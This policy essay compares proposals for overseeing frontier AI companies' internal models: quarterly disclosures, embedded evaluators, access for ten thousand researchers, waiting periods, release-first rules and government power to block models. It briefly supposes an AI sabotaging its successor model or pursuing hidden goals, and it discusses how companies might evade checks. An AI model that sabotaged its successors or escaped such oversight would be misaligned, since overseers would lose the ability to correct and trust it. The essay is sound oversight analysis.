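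Securities law helps investors by requiring companies with publicly traded shares to report their finances every quarter and describe the main risks to their business. These companies must also disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. No equivalent deadline exists for disclosing that an internal model has a dangerous new ability. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company's silence isn't fraud under the main antifraud rule unless it makes something else the company said misleading.

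Securities law has already led to some disclosure about AI research. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress. Safety policies can also matter to shareholders. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced new limits on using AI to improve AI. But investors need to know how a danger affects the value of their shares, which is a narrower question than how it affects everyone else.

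The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

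### What companies could be made to disclose

Researchers and executives have proposed several ways to reveal more about AI development. The table compares five by what each would reveal, who would learn it and the main objection.

| Proposal | What it reveals | Who learns it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular disclosures about internal models | Their abilities, uses, safeguards and governance | Regulators in detail, the public in outline | Companies may comply on paper only |
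| Outside evaluators in each company | Whether its safety practices work as it claims | The evaluators, and the public if they may publish | They are expensive and may depend on the company |
| Access for thousands of researchers | How the model behaves under many different tests | The researchers, and then the public | Rivals could learn from the model |
| A wait before a model helps build its successor | Nothing directly | Nobody, unless other rules require disclosure | Rivals that don't wait could get ahead |
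| Public release during that wait | What the model can do | Everyone, including rivals | Criminals could misuse it |

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. The questions cover what the models can do, what they do in practice, how the company keeps them safe and who supervises them. For example, a company would say whether its models typically work without human direction for seconds, hours or days, and roughly how many employees have access to them. If answering everything is too much, four questions come first:

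- Which worrying behaviours does the company look for, and what will it do if it finds them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The public would learn much more from answers to these questions than from SB 53, but a company could still comply without revealing much. For example, it could truthfully report that experts review every change, even if each expert had only a few seconds to approve thousands of lines of AI-written code. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may avoid examining their own practices closely if they have to disclose unfavourable findings. A developer could also cite a competitor's weaker practices to justify its own.

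Some disclosures are more useful to rivals than others. If a company revealed a sudden shift of compute towards internal research, its competitors might speed up their own research. The proposed solution is to give regulators the exact figures and publish only a summary. This protects the company's plans, but the public must then rely on officials who, in California, can't stop the project.

Companies' answers are also hard to check. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little reason to mislead, because a false answer would leave a written record, but that record is useful only if someone later discovers the truth. Amodei has acknowledged a similar weakness in Anthropic's own reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

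*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter AI bill, reached a similar conclusion before SB 53 became law. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combines disclosure with independent checks. It cited the history of tobacco companies, whose own scientists knew of dangers from smoking that the companies publicly denied. A rule that let each company choose its own evidence would have done little to expose this.

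### Evaluators with access like an employee's

Outside evaluators could check whether a company's disclosures are true. Amodei wants every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If a company claims that experts check everything, evaluators could find out whether those checks last only a few seconds, and interview the people doing them. They could also compare a confidential risk report with the public version.

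A large company can easily afford a few dozen outside evaluators, though they create some risk of leaks. Their independence is harder to guarantee, because a company that chooses its evaluators can replace anyone who causes trouble, and one that controls their reports can redact them, as METR found. Financial auditing had similar problems. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and failed to stop a huge accounting fraud. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors and restricting the consulting work they could sell to the companies they audit.

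In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a government agency or government-licensed private firms should test advanced models. That would reduce companies' influence over the results, although the agency would have to hire people whom AI companies can pay far more. The California report also recommended legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. A company's terms of use can currently forbid tests that would reveal a fault.

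Evaluators would be more useful against mistakes than against deliberate misuse. They might notice unusual experiments or missing records, but executives planning to misuse a model would have a strong reason to keep evaluators away from it. A rule that gives evaluators access to every internal model works only if somebody can verify that the developer has disclosed them all.

### Access for ten thousand researchers

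Kokotajlo wants companies to let at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model they still use internally. The researchers would look for dangerous behaviour through a monitored connection and never receive the weights. Once a company's models reached certain scores, the company would also publish its best internal results and a safety case, which is an argument that its work doesn't endanger the public. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission.

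Computing costs alone don't make this unrealistic. If each of 10,000 researchers used $100 of computing a day, the total would be $1 million a day, or about $90 million a quarter. That would add about 1% to Anthropic's spending on computing. Checking the researchers' identities and monitoring their work would cost more, but the expense would still be modest for a company of that size.

The main objection to openness is that it would help rivals. Kokotajlo expects Chinese spies to find out anyway, and argues that safety cases don't help anyone build AI faster. These answers are convincing for test scores and safety cases, but much less so for access to the model itself, because a rival could distil it by training another model on its answers. If ten thousand researchers had access and one in a thousand secretly worked for a competitor, that would be ten people. Monitoring might catch them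 if they collected millions of answers, but probably not if they learned a few valuable ideas.

The access could be narrower without losing its main benefit. A company could refuse requests for help with AI research and give researchers who study hidden goals more freedom than others. These limits would give the company some control over what outsiders could discover, so the embedded evaluators would need to check that it was restricting only what it claimed to.

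### A wait before the next generation

Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow AI research rather than directly expose it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait would give evaluators time to examine the model before it helped design another.

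Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, because the company would have to wait with each new model. These are medians from a highly uncertain forecast, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

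Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude could take AI to a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits would add only twelve weeks.

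The strongest objection to a long wait is that it would help competitors who ignored it. A law could bind all American companies, but not Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he thinks it would probably also require an international agreement. America may be able to wait two or three months without one, but that won't allow time for years of safety research.

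The rule would also be hard to enforce against a secretive developer. An inspector would need to know that a new model existed, when its training ended and whether anyone had used it for research. Enforcing a waiting period therefore requires a complete list of internal models and records of how employees use them. Without these, companies that obey the rule would fall behind those that cheat.

### Releasing the model first

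Patel proposes that a company be allowed to use a new model to build its successor only after offering the model to the public for at least 90 days. He thinks this would alert citizens and governments to what AI can do, let many people discover its faults, and stop one company from keeping the best AI to itself.

This would work better against abuse than any other proposal in the table. Insiders couldn't develop the next AI using one much stronger than everyone else has, and other people would have similar tools for resisting them. Patel would let the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that research during the wait.

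Releasing a model to the public risks misuse. It might be able to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, for example, and the company's filters might not always stop it. Patel argues that such a model is even less suitable for building its successor, because a company that can't catch its AI helping a terrorist might also miss it sabotaging the next model. He compares keeping the model for internal use to leaving a dog at home with a baby because it is too dangerous for the park.

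The comparison is reasonable if the danger comes from the AI's own goals, but less so if it comes from the AI's users. Suppose one person in a million would try to use an AI to make a biological weapon. There would be about 1,000 such people among a billion users, but probably none among 5,000 employees. An obedient AI with imperfect filters could therefore be fairly safe inside the company and dangerous outside it.

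Patel's rule would immediately affect Anthropic, which has paused general releases but can still use its new models for research after 14 days. The rule would delay that research until 90 days after the public release. A company that needed two months to prepare each release would wait about five months in all. It would also have a new reason to rush its safeguards, so someone independent would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

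### The power to stop a project

These disclosures matter little if a company can publish an alarming result and continue. Amodei supported transparency laws in 2025, when he thought the risks were still too uncertain to regulate precisely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the evidence is now strong enough for binding rules. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass independent safety tests. Under his proposal, evaluators would test each model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

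His November proposal, as Lifland quotes it, would extend that power to training and internal use. This would close an important gap, because a rule that only blocked public releases would encourage a company to keep its most dangerous model private and continue using it. Regulators already control some unreleased products, such as new chemicals in the United States, an example given by Stix and colleagues. A company that wants to test a new chemical with a few customers before selling it widely has to show the Environmental Protection Agency that the test won't cause unreasonable harm. It must then keep to the quantity and number of people it declared.

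Officials could abuse such a power, for example by blocking a company that had criticised the president and approving one that had donated to the president's campaign. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent secret, arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that contested judgements can be avoided, because the science of measuring AI risk is still immature. He supports the power anyway, since the alternative is to let companies judge the risks of their own projects.

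Favouritism would be easier to detect if an agency published the reasons for its decisions. But a full explanation might reveal how the model works or how to misuse it, so the agency would have to choose what to leave out, as companies do now. A court that could examine the whole file in private would provide some protection, though the judge would need technical advisers chosen by neither the company nor the agency.

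A federal law could also weaken existing oversight if it overrode the state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't think compliance should protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Lawsuits give people outside government a way to obtain documents and punish carelessness. But they usually come after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe that a company can't pay for or undo.

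### If the government is the developer

Most of these proposals assume that the government isn't building the AI itself. If it were, a regulator might have to stop a project that the president wanted to continue. The project could keep evaluators on site, but they would need clearances and could not tell the public what they found. Officials would almost certainly refuse to release the model to everyone or to let ten thousand researchers use it. Companies working on the project would have to leave classified facts out of their reports to investors.

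Congress could still impose a waiting period as a condition of funding. It could also require the project to keep a committee informed, as it did with atomic energy in 1946, and give that committee enough technical staff to test the AI for itself. But its members might share the officials' enthusiasm, as members of the atomic energy committee did, and if they ignored a warning, voters would have no way of knowing.
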